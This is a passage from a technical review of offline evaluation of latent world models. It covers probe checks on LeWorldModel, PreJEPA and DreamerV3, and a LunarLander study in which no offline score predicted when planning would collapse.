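| Finger Spin | 3 LeWorldModel training runs | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On the cheetah task, LeWorldModel's latents contained the speed, but its predictions of how actions would change the speed were far worse than predicting no change. An overall prediction error could easily have hidden this, because the predicted change in the whole latent pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89. The part of that change that encoded speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. If an unrelated prediction is g times too large, R² is about −g², which gives −2.9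 to −6.8 and agrees well with the table.

The evidence against the predictor is strong for those checkpoints, even though the probe could barely detect the real effects of actions in the same trials. But the severe failure didn't appear in PreJEPA, or in two of the three LeWorldModel runs on Finger Spin, a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. In every case, the predictions were still less accurate than the probe's readings of the real outcomes.

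The result can also depend on which internal numbers the tester probes. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* tested six sets of these numbers in DreamerV3 at four checkpoints. Only the raw scores behind the model's probability distribution over latents passed the first check at all four. The latent that the model samples from that distribution never passed, so a tester who probed only the sample would have concluded that the encoder had lost the information.

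These checks are useful for diagnosing a model, but the paper doesn't test whether they can be used to choose a better checkpoint. They can also rank models differently from operator error, the simpler measure. LeWorldModel's operator error on the cheetah task was less than half that of TD-MPC2, yet LeWorldModel did worst when the test compared the effects of different actions. The three checks also need a simulator to execute the alternative actions, so they can't be run in a single pass.

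### A case where no offline measure worked

Smolyanskiy and Shock's LunarLander study is the strongest evidence against relying on any such score. None of the measures they screened, including their own reward observability fraction, reliably predicted when planning would break down. Their further experiments help explain why.

Researchers trained a Dreamer-style model on 872 landings flown by people, saved 100 checkpoints per run, and tested each checkpoint by using it to plan in 20 episodes. In some runs, planning improved and then collapsed, while the loss on held-out recordings kept falling. Planning collapsed in five of eight runs that used the same code with different seeds.

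One seed collapsed on one type of GPU but not on another. Its smoothed return peaked at 99 and ended around −32 on an RTX 3080, but peaked at 168 and ended around 158 on an RTX 5090. Smolyanskiy and Shock found no sign of the cause in the models' performance on recorded data.

They also tried a fixed alarm that flagged a run if the fraction fell too far below its earlier peak. They set the threshold on 19 runs and then applied it to 13 later ones. The alarm detected two collapses, missed seven and was false once.

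Testing the planner didn't distinguish healthy runs from collapsing ones either. The test measured, in nine runs, how much better the model predicted the planner's actions would do than the human pilot's from the same states. The predicted advantage was about the same, 59 to 64, in both kinds of run. This test resembles sobriety but is weaker, because a planner can actually fly better than a person, while no actions can beat the expert's at reaching the expert's own destination. VIScore itself hasn't been tried on this task.

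Part of the difficulty is that the return depends heavily on rare events. A crash subtracts 100 points, but when the models simulated a recorded crash 25 steps ahead, they predicted a penalty of only 7 to 10. Smolyanskiy and Shock found this underestimate in every run they checked, so it explains why planning is fragile on this task but not which runs collapse. They conclude that anyone choosing a checkpoint for it should run a few real planning tests.
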